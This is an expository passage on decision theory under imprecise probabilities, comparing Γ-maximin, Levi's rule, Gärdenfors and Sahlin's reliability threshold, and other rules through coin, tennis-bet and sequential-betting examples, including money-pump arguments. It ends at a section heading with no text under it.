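Levi considers this irrational. Just as an agent should not judge a proposition true if it has ruled the proposition out as impossible, he argues, it should not choose an option if every distribution it permits makes some other option better. Γ-maximin also compares minimums that come from different distributions. Option 3 is at its lowest when p = 0.28 and option 2 when p = 0.70, but the coin can't have both chances of heads. Option 5 is better than option 3 only when p is below 0.35, which is a sixth of the range, and then by at most 0.07. When p = 0.70, it is worse by 0.35.

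A defender of Γ-maximin can answer that the agent has no probabilities over the values of p, so it can't treat a sixth of the range as improbable. An agent that knew p was 0.30 would take option 2, but for an agent that doesn't know p, option 2 may be worth only 1.20. If the agent has reason to want a guaranteed minimum expected payoff, option 5 has the highest.

The disagreement is about whether a guarantee is valuable in itself or matters only when expected utility cannot settle the choice. A designer who must promise a minimum level of performance has a reason to take the first view. But that reason comes from the designer's aims and does not follow from imprecision alone.

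If the agent can randomise, the two sides can agree on an option in the coin example. The 20–80 lottery over options 2 and 3 has the highest lower expectation of any lottery over the six options, and it is also E-admissible. The statistician Abraham Wald proved more generally that, when all mixtures are available and certain other conditions hold, an option with the highest minimum also maximises expected utility under some distribution, which he called the least favorable one. In the coin example, that distribution is p = 0.4. Levi replies that having all mixtures available is the exception.

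When the credal set includes its boundary, any option that Γ-maximin selects is maximal, because an option that was better under every distribution would also have a higher minimum expectation. This can fail when the boundary is missing, as Schervish and colleagues show with a variant of their example. Suppose the probability of the first state can be anything above 0.4, up to and including 0.75. A bet that pays 1 in that state then has the same lower expectation as a fixed payoff of 0.4, so the two tie under Γ-maximin, even though the bet is better under every distribution. An agent can avoid this problem by rejecting non-maximal options before applying Γ-maximin.

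### Discarding poorly supported distributions

Gärdenfors and Sahlin described a Miss Julie considering bets on three tennis matches. She knows the players in match A well and expects an even contest. She knows nothing about the players in match B. She has heard that one player in match C is excellent and the other is an amateur, but not which is which. If she had to name a probability, she would give each player 0.5 in all three matches. A Bayesian with those probabilities would have to treat the same bet alike in all three, but Gärdenfors and Sahlin thought it reasonable to bet on match A and not on B or C.

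In Gärdenfors and Sahlin's theory, the agent begins with all the distributions that its knowledge does not rule out. It ranks them by *epistemic reliability*, which depends on the quality and amount of evidence behind each one, and drops those below a threshold. It then applies Γ-maximin to the rest.

Suppose Miss Julie can bet on player 1 in each match, winning 12 units if player 1 wins and losing 10 otherwise. If the chance that player 1 wins is q, the bet's expected utility is 22q − 10.

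| Match | Values of q that pass the threshold | Lowest expected utility | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | bet |
| B | 0 to 1 | −10 | decline |
| C | 0.1 and 0.9 | −7.8 | decline |

The values for match C come from Levi's reply to Gärdenfors and Sahlin, *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice* (1982). In that match, a chance of 0.5 does not pass the threshold. Miss Julie is confident that the contest is uneven, so she has reason to reject 0.5, the average of her two distributions.

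Match B is the limiting case in which the agent has no relevant information. No distribution is more reliable than any other, so the agent keeps them all and compares worst payoffs. Match A is the opposite limit, where the agent knows the chances and maximises expected utility. Weirich points out in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules* that Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule thus connects two cases that decision theory had usually handled with separate rules.

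In the coin example, the threshold can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent drops values of p below 0.40 or above 0.60 because it judges that they have too little support.

| Option | Lower expectation, p from 0.28 to 0.70 | Lower expectation, p from 0.40 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 0.932 | 1.46 |

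The agent now takes option 3 instead of option 5. It switches when the lowest remaining value of p rises above 0.35, regardless of the upper limit.

### Who sets the threshold

Weirich notes that Gärdenfors and Sahlin do not define reliability exactly, though they encourage readers to think of it as the likelihood that a distribution is the correct objective one. With a coin, one possible measure is how well a value of p predicts the tosses so far, compared with the value that predicts them best. If the coin has landed heads in 10 of 20 tosses, the best value is 0.5, and the rating of any other value is

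(4p(1 − p))¹⁰.

The rating is about 0.17 at p = 0.30, 0.39 at p = 0.35 and 0.66 at p = 0.40. With a threshold of 0.17, the agent keeps values from about 0.30 to 0.70 and takes option 5, but with any threshold above 0.39, it takes option 3. If the coin had landed heads in 100 of 200 tosses, the rating at p = 0.35 would be below 0.0001, and the agent would take option 3 under almost any threshold. The threshold therefore matters most when the agent has little evidence, which is also when it is most likely to need a credal set.

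The evidence determines the distributions' ratings, but not the threshold a distribution must meet to be kept. In Weirich's account, the threshold depends on how much *epistemic risk* the agent will accept, meaning the risk of dropping the correct distribution. A higher threshold brings more of this risk. Setting it requires judging which errors the agent can tolerate, so the person who sets it should consider the consequences of an error.

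If the coin's real chance of heads were 0.28 and the agent had dropped that value, the agent would take option 3 and lose only 0.07 compared with option 5. In the suppliers' contract, an agent that dropped every x below 0.5 would accept, because its lower expectation would be 5. But if x were really 0.3, the contract would be worth −15. So a threshold that is harmless for the coin could lead to a large loss on the contract. If the threshold can vary between decisions, however, someone has to set it before seeing which option it would select, because otherwise the agent could justify almost any choice by adjusting it.

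Weirich finds the rule unbalanced because it lets the agent choose how much epistemic risk to take but not how cautious to be about outcomes. The rule always compares minimums, so an agent can't be careful about evidence and bold about outcomes.

He also observes that the rule needs a suitable division of the world into states. Suppose Miss Julie described the bet on match B as having a single outcome, "I have bet on player 1", and valued it by averaging over a win and a loss. The bet would then be worth 1 whatever happened, and the rule would no longer take the worst case into account. The rule therefore needs outcomes described in enough detail that adding more would not change their utilities.

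Weirich explores an alternative from the statistician I. J. Good, who required only E-admissibility: an agent may take any option that maximises expected utility under at least one probability distribution in its set. Weirich accommodates caution by including an option's risk in its outcome. If the agent dislikes depending on unknown chances, it assigns lower utility to every outcome of an option that involves them.

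The coin example needs only a small adjustment of this kind. Suppose the agent subtracts 0.1 from every payoff of the five options that depend on the coin. At p = 0.4, the best of those five is then worth 2.3, so option 5, the safe option, is best and becomes E-admissible. The agent can then choose it and still satisfy Levi's requirement. However, the agent's utilities now depend on how little it knows, so it has to revise them whenever its evidence improves. An observer who can adjust the discount freely can also explain almost any cautious choice.

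### Expected utility first, security second

Levi applies a series of tests in a fixed order, each only to the options that passed the one before. The agent first finds the E-admissible options. If more than one remains, it chooses the one with the highest security level, which is the worst result an option can have. If two options tie, it can compare their second-worst results, and so on. Levi also has an intermediate test for whether the agent can make a choice that leaves the matter open, but he sets it aside for gambles because it rarely affects them.

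Of the three E-admissible options in the coin example, options 1 and 2 have a worst payoff of 0 and option 3 has a worst payoff of 2, so the agent takes option 3. Option 5 has a higher security level, but the agent has already ruled it out because it is not E-admissible.

The worst result depends on what the agent counts as a result. Levi describes three ways to decide:

- Count each final payoff. The security levels of options 1, 2 and 3 are then 0, 0 and 2.
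- Count each possible chance of heads, and value the option by its expected utility at that chance. The security levels are then 1.12, 1.20 and 2.28.
- Count the option as having one result that is certain to happen. Its security level is then its expected utility, which varies with p, so comparing security levels cannot settle the choice.

Levi thinks that no principle of rationality selects one of these methods, and that the method an agent uses reflects what it cares about, as its utilities do. He expects few people to use the third method, but would not call anyone irrational for using it.

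The method of setting security levels matters in Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow. All four bets can pay nothing, so if the agent uses final payoffs, their security levels are equal and either bet in each pair is allowed. If it uses the expected payoff under each of the 61 possible compositions of the urn, the security level is 33.3 for the bet on red and 0 for the bet on blue. In the other pair, it is 66.7 for blue or yellow and 33.3 for red or yellow, so the agent makes the choices that Ellsberg described. Gärdenfors and Sahlin had objected that Levi's theory could not explain these choices. Levi replied that this was true of a method he had favored in a 1974 footnote, but that he had since withdrawn the suggestion that it was the only rational one.

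For a simple bet, Levi's rule often agrees with Γ-maximin. Suppose that the permissible probabilities for player 1 winning match B run from 3/8 to 5/8, and someone offers Miss Julie a bet that pays 1 if player 1 wins. Buying is the only E-admissible choice if the price is below 3/8, and refusing is the only one if the price is above 5/8. Between these prices both are E-admissible, but refusing is more secure because she cannot lose anything by it. She therefore buys only at prices up to 3/8, the bet's lower expectation.

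### Adding an option that the agent does not take

Under Levi's rule, adding an option that the agent does not take can change which of the other options it takes. Suppose the agent can choose only between options 3 and 5. Option 5 is better when p is below 0.35 and option 3 is better when p is above 0.35, so both are E-admissible. Option 5 has the higher security level, so the agent takes it. If option 2 is also available, option 5 is no longer E-admissible, and the agent takes option 3.

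Choices that fit a ranking never change in this way. They satisfy what economists call *property α*, which requires that an option acceptable in a larger menu remain acceptable when some of the other options are removed. Option 3 is acceptable from options 2, 3 and 5, but not from options 3 and 5. Gärdenfors and Sahlin considered this violation a strong objection to Levi's theory.

His own example has larger stakes. Miss Julie knows nothing about the chance, q, that player 1 wins match B, so q can be anything from 0 to 1. She has three options:

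| Option | Player 1 wins | Player 2 wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on player 1 | 55 | −45 | 100q − 45 |
| Bet on player 2 | −46 | 54 | 54 − 100q |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she can only bet on player 1 or refuse, both options are E-admissible, and she refuses because refusing is more secure. When she can also bet on player 2, refusing is never best, because the better of the two bets is worth at least 4.5 at every value of q. Both bets are E-admissible, and the worst result of betting on player 1 is −45, compared with −46 for player 2. So Levi's rule recommends betting on player 1, while Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule recommends refusing.

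Levi answers the objection about menus by distinguishing an admissible option from a best one. When expected utility does not rank two options, an agent can choose one without judging it better. Property α is compelling for an agent whose choices express a ranking, but Levi denies that the agent has one here. Option 5 has the highest security level in both menus, but security counts only among the options that expected utility has not eliminated, and different options are eliminated in each menu.

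In the coin example, when only options 3 and 5 are available, the agent can defend option 5 by pointing out that p may be below 0.35, in which case option 5 is better than option 3. This defense fails once option 2 is available, because option 2 is better than option 5 at all of those values. But the agent then takes option 3 instead of option 2, even though option 3 is still worse than option 5 at those values and no safer than it was before.

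Levi's distinction shows that an agent can follow his rule without contradicting itself, but in practice anyone who controls the menu can still influence the choice. To move the agent from option 5 to option 3, a person can add a version of option 2 that pays 0.24 less on both heads and tails. This version is still worth 2.36 at p = 0.35 and more at lower values, so it still prevents option 5 from being best anywhere. An agent that generates its own options has a related problem, since its choice may depend on whether its search happened to find an option it will not use.

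E-admissibility on its own satisfies property α. The further comparison of security levels causes the violation. But E-admissibility has another menu effect, which Levi also accepts. Option 5 is E-admissible when the only alternative is option 2 or the only alternative is option 3, but not when both are available. Maximality satisfies property α and doesn't have this other effect.

### Possible distributions and permissible ones

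Levi's main objection to Gärdenfors and Sahlin is that they treat probability distributions as hypotheses that may be true or false. Suppose Miss Julie thinks that exactly one of the two distributions for match C is true, and gives a probability of w to the one on which player 1 wins with probability 0.9. Her probability that player 1 will win should then be

0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w.

If w is 1/2, this is 0.5. She should use this probability for betting, but it is neither of the two she was supposed to consider possible. If she is uncertain about w as well, the same problem arises one level up. She could avoid it by having no opinion at any level about which distribution is more likely, but then she would have no basis for ranking distributions by reliability.

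To avoid the contradiction, Levi distinguishes chances from the agent's own probabilities. The chance that player 1 wins is a fact about the players and the conditions of play, so an agent can be uncertain about it and collect evidence for one value over another. The agent's own probabilities are neither true nor false. The agent permits itself to use only some of them to calculate expected utility, and no distribution in the credal set is more reliable than the rest.

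Gärdenfors and Sahlin could accept this correction without giving up much. Weirich reads them as having objective probabilities in mind from the start, and on that reading the reliability ratings have a clear meaning for a coin. The ratings also don't have to be weights for averaging. The figure of 0.39 for p = 0.35 describes how well that value predicts the tosses. Turning it into a probability that p is 0.35 would require a starting distribution over p, which the agent may not have. The correction is less helpful when the credal set consists of experts' opinions about a single event. There may be no objective chance for an opinion to match, so it is harder to explain what it means for an opinion to be reliable.

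Given this reading, Levi raises a further objection. Suppose Miss Julie has no grounds for ruling out any chance of player 1 winning, from 0 to 1, but her permissible probabilities for that outcome run only from 3/8 to 5/8. Someone offers her a bet that gains 7/8 if player 1 wins and loses 1/8 otherwise. Its expected utility is at least 1/4 under every permissible probability, so she should accept. But an agent that maximised the minimum expected utility over possible chances would refuse the bet, because its expected utility is −1/8 if the chance is 0.

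This result depends on keeping every chance in the set. If Miss Julie's evidence is good enough to limit her probabilities to between 3/8 and 5/8, Gärdenfors and Sahlin can say that it also makes the extreme chances unreliable, so she should drop them. If she kept only the chances from 3/8 to 5/8, their rule would recommend the bet too, as Levi acknowledges.

The two-bet example can't be answered in this way, because no chance is more reliable than another. Gärdenfors and Sahlin described the cautious option in a similar case as "intuitively the best option" and Levi's approach as "unrealistically optimistic". Levi replied that he uses security only after the agent's beliefs have failed to settle the choice, so using it doesn't reflect any expectation that things will go well. He also found it hard to see how refusing both bets could be best, since Miss Julie would take one of them if she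 knew q, whatever q was.

But Miss Julie doesn't know q and has to choose one of the bets. If q is 0, the bet on player 1 is certain to lose 45 units. She selects it over the other bet because its worst payoff is one unit better, which is a weak reason for taking a risk of this size. Levi's argument shows that some bet is worth taking, but it is little help in working out which one.

If Miss Julie could choose between the two bets by tossing a fair coin, her expected payoff would be 4.5 whoever won. Γ-maximin and Levi's rule would then both select this lottery, provided she valued lotteries by their expected payoff in each state. The two rules disagree most when she cannot toss a coin.

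Levi's rule is also more sensitive than Γ-maximin to small changes in payoffs. If each bet paid 10 less in both states, both would have negative expected utility at q = 0.5. Refusing would be best there, so it would become E-admissible, and Levi's rule would recommend it. Γ-maximin recommends refusing with either set of payoffs, even though at least one bet is favorable at every q with the original payoffs, while both may be unfavorable with the reduced ones.

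### An ordering or independence

Schervish and colleagues describe the choice between Γ-maximin and E-admissibility as one between two parts of expected utility theory. Γ-maximin ranks all options but violates independence. E-admissibility does not rank all options, but it respects independence in the sense that, if two options are not E-admissible, no lottery over them is E-admissible when added to the menu. The lottery's expected utility is an average of theirs, so under each distribution, some other option is still better.

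Under Γ-maximin, an agent can choose a lottery over two options that it rejects individually. The agent rejects options 2 and 3 in favor of option 5, but it would choose a lottery with a 20% chance of option 2 and an 80% chance of option 3 over option 5. This will seem sensible to someone who thinks of the lottery as a hedge, but irrational to someone who thinks that a lottery can't be better than everything it might lead to.

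An agent can't keep both parts and still use a credal set with more than one member. If it satisfied Gilboa and Schmeidler's other assumptions and the full independence axiom, and was not indifferent between all acts, it would maximise expected utility under a single distribution.

An agent that ranks its options can give each one a score that stays the same when the menu changes, which makes its choices easier to predict and audit, but giving up independence causes difficulties when it makes several decisions in sequence. An agent that follows Levi's rule always has a distribution that supports its choice, but an observer cannot predict that choice without knowing the whole menu.

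### Regret and weighted extremes

Two other kinds of rule use more than the lower expectation. *Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage suggested, picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available option is smallest. From the six options it picks option 5, whose largest shortfall is 0.53. Its choice also depends on which other options are available, but in the opposite direction from Levi's rule. From options 3 and 5 it picks option 3, which falls short by at most 0.07, but when option 2 is added it picks option 5. Weighted rules, associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, give a weight of w to an option's upper expectation and 1 − w to its lower expectation. For the coin, such a rule picks option 5 if w is below 1/6, option 3 if w is between 1/6 and 6/7, and option 2 if w is higher. A weighted rule ranks all options, but the agent needs a reason for its choice of w, and its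 evidence about the coin does not supply one.

| Rule | Choice from the six options | Good for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | 5 | guaranteeing the highest minimum expected utility; scores that do not depend on the menu | can pick an option that is never best; violates independence |
| Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule | 5 or 3, depending on the threshold | evidence that supports some distributions much better than others | someone has to set and justify the threshold |
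| Levi's rule | 3 | choices that are best under some distribution, with security deciding among them | an option that the agent does not take can change its choice |
| Minimax regret | 5 | limiting how far the agent can fall short of the best available option | depends on the menu |
| Weighted upper and lower expectations | 5, 3 or 2, depending on the weight | adjusting the degree of caution | the evidence does not determine the weight |

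## Making several decisions in sequence

An agent that faces several decisions in a row can apply its rule to each one as it comes. If it uses a credal set, its choices can together leave it worse off than other choices available to it would have, whatever the true probabilities are. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) uses a case of this kind to argue that a perfectly rational agent never has imprecise probabilities.

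Let H be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses 10 units if H is true and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. Someone offers the agent bet A and then, as soon as it has answered, bet B. The agent knows that both offers are coming, and it learns nothing about the weather in between. Its probability for H, p, can be anything from 0.1 to 0.8.

Bet A is worth 15 − 25p, which ranges from −5 to 12.5. Bet B is worth 25p − 10, which ranges from −7.5 to 10. If the agent applies Γ-maximin to each bet alone, it refuses both, because both lower expectations are below 0. But accepting both would have paid 5 for certain.

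The screening rules do not prevent this. Accepting A is better than refusing it when p is below 0.6, and accepting B is better when p is above 0.4. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit either answer to each bet, so an agent that takes the bets one at a time may refuse both. The result is different if the agent compares the four possible plans:

| Plan | Payoff if H | Payoff if not H | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Best when p is |
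|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Accept only A | −10 | 15 | −5 | 12.5 | at most 0.4 |
| Accept only B | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 | at least 0.6 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

All three screening rules now eliminate the plan of refusing both bets and keep the other plans. Γ-maximin selects the plan of accepting both bets. Levi's rule also selects it, because it has the highest security level of the three E-admissible plans.

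### Elga's case for precise probabilities

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this situation accepts at least one of the bets. An agent with a single probability p always does, since every p is below 0.6 or above 0.4. He gives no further argument for the premise, but asks the reader to imagine an agent that cares only about money, knows exactly which bets it will be offered, and still turns down both.

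Elga then looks for a rule that would let an agent with a credal set satisfy the premise. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its range, 0.45, and would accept both bets. But it would also have to set a price of exactly 45 on a ticket that pays 100 if it rains. Elga argues that evidence too thin to support a probability of exactly 0.45 is also too thin to support a price of exactly 45. The agent could instead let its answer to A affect its answer to B, but Elga rejects the versions of this rule that he considers.

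His conclusion is about perfect rationality. He notes that the theories of Gärdenfors and Sahlin and of Gilboa and Schmeidler can be read as advice for agents that are not perfectly rational, and his argument does not affect them on that reading. He also allows that the same evidence may permit more than one precise probability.

### Looking ahead to the next bet

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga evaluates bet A as if bet B did not exist. An agent that knows about both offers should value each answer to A by what it will go on to do about B. An agent that uses Γ-maximin can work this out from the end:

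- If it has accepted A, accepting B gives it 5 for certain, while refusing B leaves it with A alone, which has a lower expectation of −5. It will accept B.
- If it has refused A, accepting B has a lower expectation of −7.5, while refusing B gives it 0. It will refuse B.

Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and refusing A leads to 0, so the agent accepts A and then B.

Chandler proves that such an agent takes at least one bet whatever its range of probabilities. If the lowest p is above 0.4, bet B has a positive lower expectation, so an agent that refused A would accept B. If the lowest p is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a lower expectation of at most 0 and accepting A has a lower expectation of at least 5, so the agent accepts A. The proof assumes the agent is certain that it will still follow the rule, have the same credal set and remember its answer to A when B arrives.

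Under E-admissibility, an agent that looks ahead can still refuse both bets. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse B whatever it does about A, since E-admissibility permits both. If p is 0.8, refusing A is worth 5, the average of 10 and 0, while accepting A is worth 0, the average of 5 and −5. Refusing A is therefore E-admissible. When the agent is then offered B, refusing is also E-admissible, because it is best if p is 0.1. No single distribution in the set supports both refusals. Chandler shows that maximality and interval dominance have the same problem. If the agent also applies Levi's security test at each step, it expects to get 5 after accepting A and 0 after refusing it, so it accepts both bets.

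*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) also argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) finds an acceptable rule that handles Elga's bets, but constructs a more elaborate sequence that is harder for such an agent to handle.

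### Whole plans and backward reasoning

A *decision tree* shows an agent's decisions and the chance events between them in the order they occur. There are two main ways to solve one. The agent can list every plan, where a plan specifies what to do at each decision it might reach, and apply its rule once, at the start, to choose among them. Or it can begin with the last decisions, work out what it would do there, and use the answers to evaluate the earlier ones. The two methods always agree for an agent that maximises expected utility under a single distribution, and they also agree for one that applies Γ-maximin to Elga's bets.

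They disagree in a simplified version of a decision tree from *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005), which adapted it from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, then chooses among the same three options as in Schervish and colleagues' two-state example: a fixed payment of 0.4, a bet that pays 1 if some event E happens, and a bet that pays 1 if E does not happen. The coin has no bearing on E, whose probability, p, is between 0.25 and 0.75.

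**Backward reasoning.** After either result, Γ-maximin takes the fixed payment, as it did in that example, so the tree is worth 0.4.

**Whole plans.** Consider the plan of betting on E if the coin lands heads and against E if it lands tails. Its expected utility is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

for every p. No other plan has a higher lower expectation, so Γ-maximin chooses this plan or its mirror image, which bets against E on heads and on E on tails.

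Suppose the agent picks the plan and the coin lands heads. The plan now requires it to bet on E, which has a lower expectation of 0.25, when it could take 0.4 for certain. Under its rule, it should abandon the plan, and the same would be true after tails. An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* if, once it has more information, it prefers to depart from the plan it judged best at the start.

The two bets hedge each other before the toss, but only one of them is left after the coin lands. This is a consequence of Γ-maximin's violation of independence. The disagreement would disappear if the agent could use a second fair coin to select a bet after the toss.

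An agent that reasons backward may pay extra to have fewer options. Suppose committing to the plan before the toss costs 0.40 and keeping every choice open costs 0.35. Reasoning backward, the agent values committing at 0.5 − 0.40 = 0.10 and staying flexible at 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05. It therefore pays more to commit, although the cheaper option would let it carry out the same plan. In other decision trees, the same kind of reasoning leads an agent to refuse free information.

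E-admissibility does better here. It rejects the fixed payment after either result, because one of the bets is always better. That leaves the same four plans that E-admissibility keeps when the agent compares whole plans.

*Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2009) describes a backward method for rules that can keep several options. The agent finds the acceptable plans for each late part of the tree, combines them into longer plans, and applies the rule again. Under maximality, for example, the fixed payment of 0.4 is acceptable after both heads and tails. But taking it in both cases is worth less than the hedging plan at every p, so the agent drops that combination when it applies the rule to the longer plans.

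This method saves work because the number of plans grows quickly. The coin tree has 3 × 3 = 9 plans, but a tree with ten possible results and three options after each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049. For this reason, Kikuti and colleagues use only backward methods. The decision rule determines whether such a method gives the same answer as comparing every plan.

### Branches the agent can no longer reach

Huntley and Troffaes also ask whether an agent's choice at some point in a tree depends on the rest of the tree. They call a method *factual* if it gives the same answer at that point whether the agent solves the whole tree or only the part still ahead. Otherwise the method is *counterfactual*, because the answer depends on events that did not happen or options the agent did not take.

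Their example has three options and an agent that rejects an option only if another yields more in every state. X yields −1 in both states, Y yields −2 in one and 2 in the other, and Z yields 0 in both. The agent first decides whether to take Z. If it does not, it chooses between X and Y. If it considers this second choice alone, it may take either option, since each yields more in one state. If it considers the whole decision tree, Z rules out X, so the agent must take Y after passing up Z, even though Z is no longer available.

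Elga's bets have the same structure. An agent that compares whole plans by any of the three screening rules must accept B once it has refused A, because all three rules reject the plan of refusing both. It could have refused B if B had been the only bet offered.

A *total preorder* is a ranking that compares every pair of options and allows ties. Huntley and Troffaes prove that for any rule that does not come from one, there is some tree in which choosing whole plans is counterfactual. A total preorder is necessary to avoid this in every tree, but it is not sufficient. Γ-maximin ranks all options, yet in the coin tree it selects a whole plan in which the agent bets after heads, while the same rule applied only to the choices that remain after heads selects taking 0.4.

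| Rule | Ranks all options | Backward method always gives the whole-plan answer | Whole-plan choices can depend on lost branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with one distribution | yes | yes | no |
| E-admissibility | no | yes | yes |
| Maximality | no | yes | yes |
| Interval dominance | no | no | yes |
| Γ-maximin | yes | no | yes |

Huntley and Troffaes know of no nontrivial factual rule that does not rely on probability and expected utility. They consider factuality desirable and recommend thinking carefully before giving it up. Their theorem concerns agents that choose whole plans, so an agent can also avoid the problem by making each choice based only on what lies ahead. Elga's bets and the coin tree show how this can leave the agent worse off.

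### Making later choices fit earlier ones

Elga considers three ways to make an agent that has refused A go on to accept B.

The agent could narrow its credal set to fit what it has done. Refusing A makes sense if p is at least 0.6, so after refusing it the agent would keep only values from 0.6 to 0.8. Bet B would then be worth at least 5, so the agent would accept it. Elga objects that the agent would change its mind about the weather without any evidence. For example, if the agent could permissibly wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho would make it confident of rain. This objection is decisive if the set represents what the evidence supports.

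The agent could keep its beliefs and plan to accept B if it refuses A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one case she refuses A and is then offered B, and in another she is offered only B. The consequences of accepting B are the same in both cases, and so are the consequences of refusing it. Elga argues that rationality therefore can't require her to accept B in the first case but leave her free to refuse it in the second. If breaking a plan costs her no money, he thinks a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

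Finally, rationality might apply to sequences as well as to single acts, so that each refusal is permissible but refusing both bets is not. Elga again answers that refusing B would make Sally irrational in one case but not the other, even though she faces the same consequences in both cases.

His objection assumes that only future consequences can matter to a choice. A defender of plans can deny this. Refusing A is part of a good plan only if the agent then accepts B, so refusing B removes the justification for having refused A. The assumption is also less relevant to a designer who can build an agent to keep to its plans, because the designer cares about the outcome of the whole sequence. An agent that keeps to an acceptable plan does not end up with 0 when it could have had 5.

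Such an agent has to remember which plan it picked, because choices that each belong to some acceptable plan can combine into an unacceptable one. In the coin tree, maximality accepts both the plan of taking 0.4 on heads and betting on E on tails, and the plan of betting on E on heads and taking 0.4 on tails. An agent that followed the first plan after heads and the second after tails would take 0.4 either way, which is worse than the hedging plan at every p. E-admissibility would have a similar problem if the fixed payment were 0.55. It would permit a bet on E after heads and a bet against E after tails, which together are worth 0.5, less than the fixed payment.

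### Money pumps and gaps in preferences

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. The standard example uses circular preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will swap tea for juice and juice for coffee, and then pay a little to get the tea back. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with arguments of this kind.

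An agent with a credal set can be money-pumped even if its preferences aren't cyclic. The suppliers' contract, for example, is worth 100x − 45, where x is between 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose the agent has 1 unit and someone offers to swap the contract for it. The contract is better if x is above 0.46, so the screening rules permit the swap. The other party then offers to cancel the contract for nothing. Cancelling is better if x is below 0.45, so the rules permit that too. An agent that makes both trades loses its unit, though the rules don't require it to make either one.

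Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes pumps that an agent's preferences force it into from those they only permit. His rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, guards against both. At each step, the agent chooses among the plans that are still acceptable, ruling out any that was worse than another available plan at an earlier step. In the contract example, swapping and then cancelling was always worse than keeping the unit, so an agent that has swapped must keep the contract.

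Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan that is worse by its own preferences than another available plan, as long as those preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. If the agent makes a new plan at every step, the proof for uncertain cases also assumes that an event's probability does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward, but the proof for backward reasoning does not need this assumption. Petersen assumes throughout that the agent's beliefs are precise and that the gaps in its preferences come from its values, so the theorems support the general strategy but do not establish it for credal sets.

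Petersen wanted to defend a proposal by Elliott Thornley for AI agents that willingly shut down, which relies on the agents having incomplete preferences. A critic could worry that the rule makes those preferences complete, because an agent that has taken the contract will refuse to cancel it for nothing, just as an agent certain that x was 0.5 would. Petersen answers that the agent was also free to keep its unit at the start, so its preferences were still incomplete. Petersen is right about the preferences, but once the agent has picked a plan, an observer may be unable to tell its behavior from that of an agent with complete preferences.

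Gustafsson is less optimistic about such escapes. He argues that foresight protects agents from the standard money pump but not from others, and that spelling out what holding to a plan involves reveals serious problems.

### What the complete class theorem shows

The *complete class theorem*, which goes back to Abraham Wald, connects these arguments to probability. A *policy* is a whole plan or a lottery over plans. One policy *dominates* another if it has at least as high an expected payoff in every state and a higher one in some state. By the theorem, if there are finitely many states and plans, every undominated policy maximises expected utility under some probability distribution over the states.

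Elga's bets show why. Plot each plan as a point, with its payoff if it rains on one axis and its payoff if it stays dry on the other. Accepting both bets is at (5, 5), A alone at (−10, 15), B alone at (15, −10) and refusing both at (0, 0). Lotteries fill in the area between these points. If a policy is undominated, no point in this area is above and to the right of it, so we can draw a straight line through it that has the whole area on one side. The slope of the line gives the probabilities. For accepting both bets, one such line is

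0.5 × (payoff if H) + 0.5 × (payoff if not H) = 5.

The other plans score 2.5, 2.5 and 0 on the left side, so accepting both is best when p is 0.5.

The theorem does count against some ways of using a credal set. In Ellsberg's urn, suppose that both choices concern the same draw and that the agent can pay 1 unit each time to get the bet it prefers. An agent using Γ-maximin would pay both times. It would then hold a bet on red and a bet on blue or yellow, which together pay 100 for certain, or 98 after the fees. The two bets it turned down also pay 100 together for certain, without the fees. Its policy is dominated, so no distribution makes it best.

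But the theorem shows only that a given policy is best under some distribution, not that an agent must have precise beliefs. The agent need not have believed that distribution or used it to choose. For example, an agent that applies Γ-maximin to Elga's four plans accepts both bets, and this plan is undominated even though the agent never settled on a value of p.

The distribution can also change from one problem to the next. The agent refuses bet A when offered only that bet, as if p were at least 0.6, and refuses bet B when offered only that one, as if p were at most 0.4. Each policy is undominated in its own problem.

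A Bayesian can reply that all of an agent's decisions are parts of one large problem, and that its overall policy should be undominated. This is reasonable, but the theorem does not determine which distribution the agent should adopt. Any distribution that gives every state a positive probability leads to an undominated policy, including one with p = 0.95, which the agent's evidence rules out.

Precise probabilities do have a practical advantage here. When payoffs are additive and one choice does not affect the other bets on offer, as with Elga's bets, an agent with precise probabilities can make each decision separately and still have an undominated policy. An agent with a credal set has to consider the decisions together, and few agents can do that for every decision they will face.

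### Consistency by design

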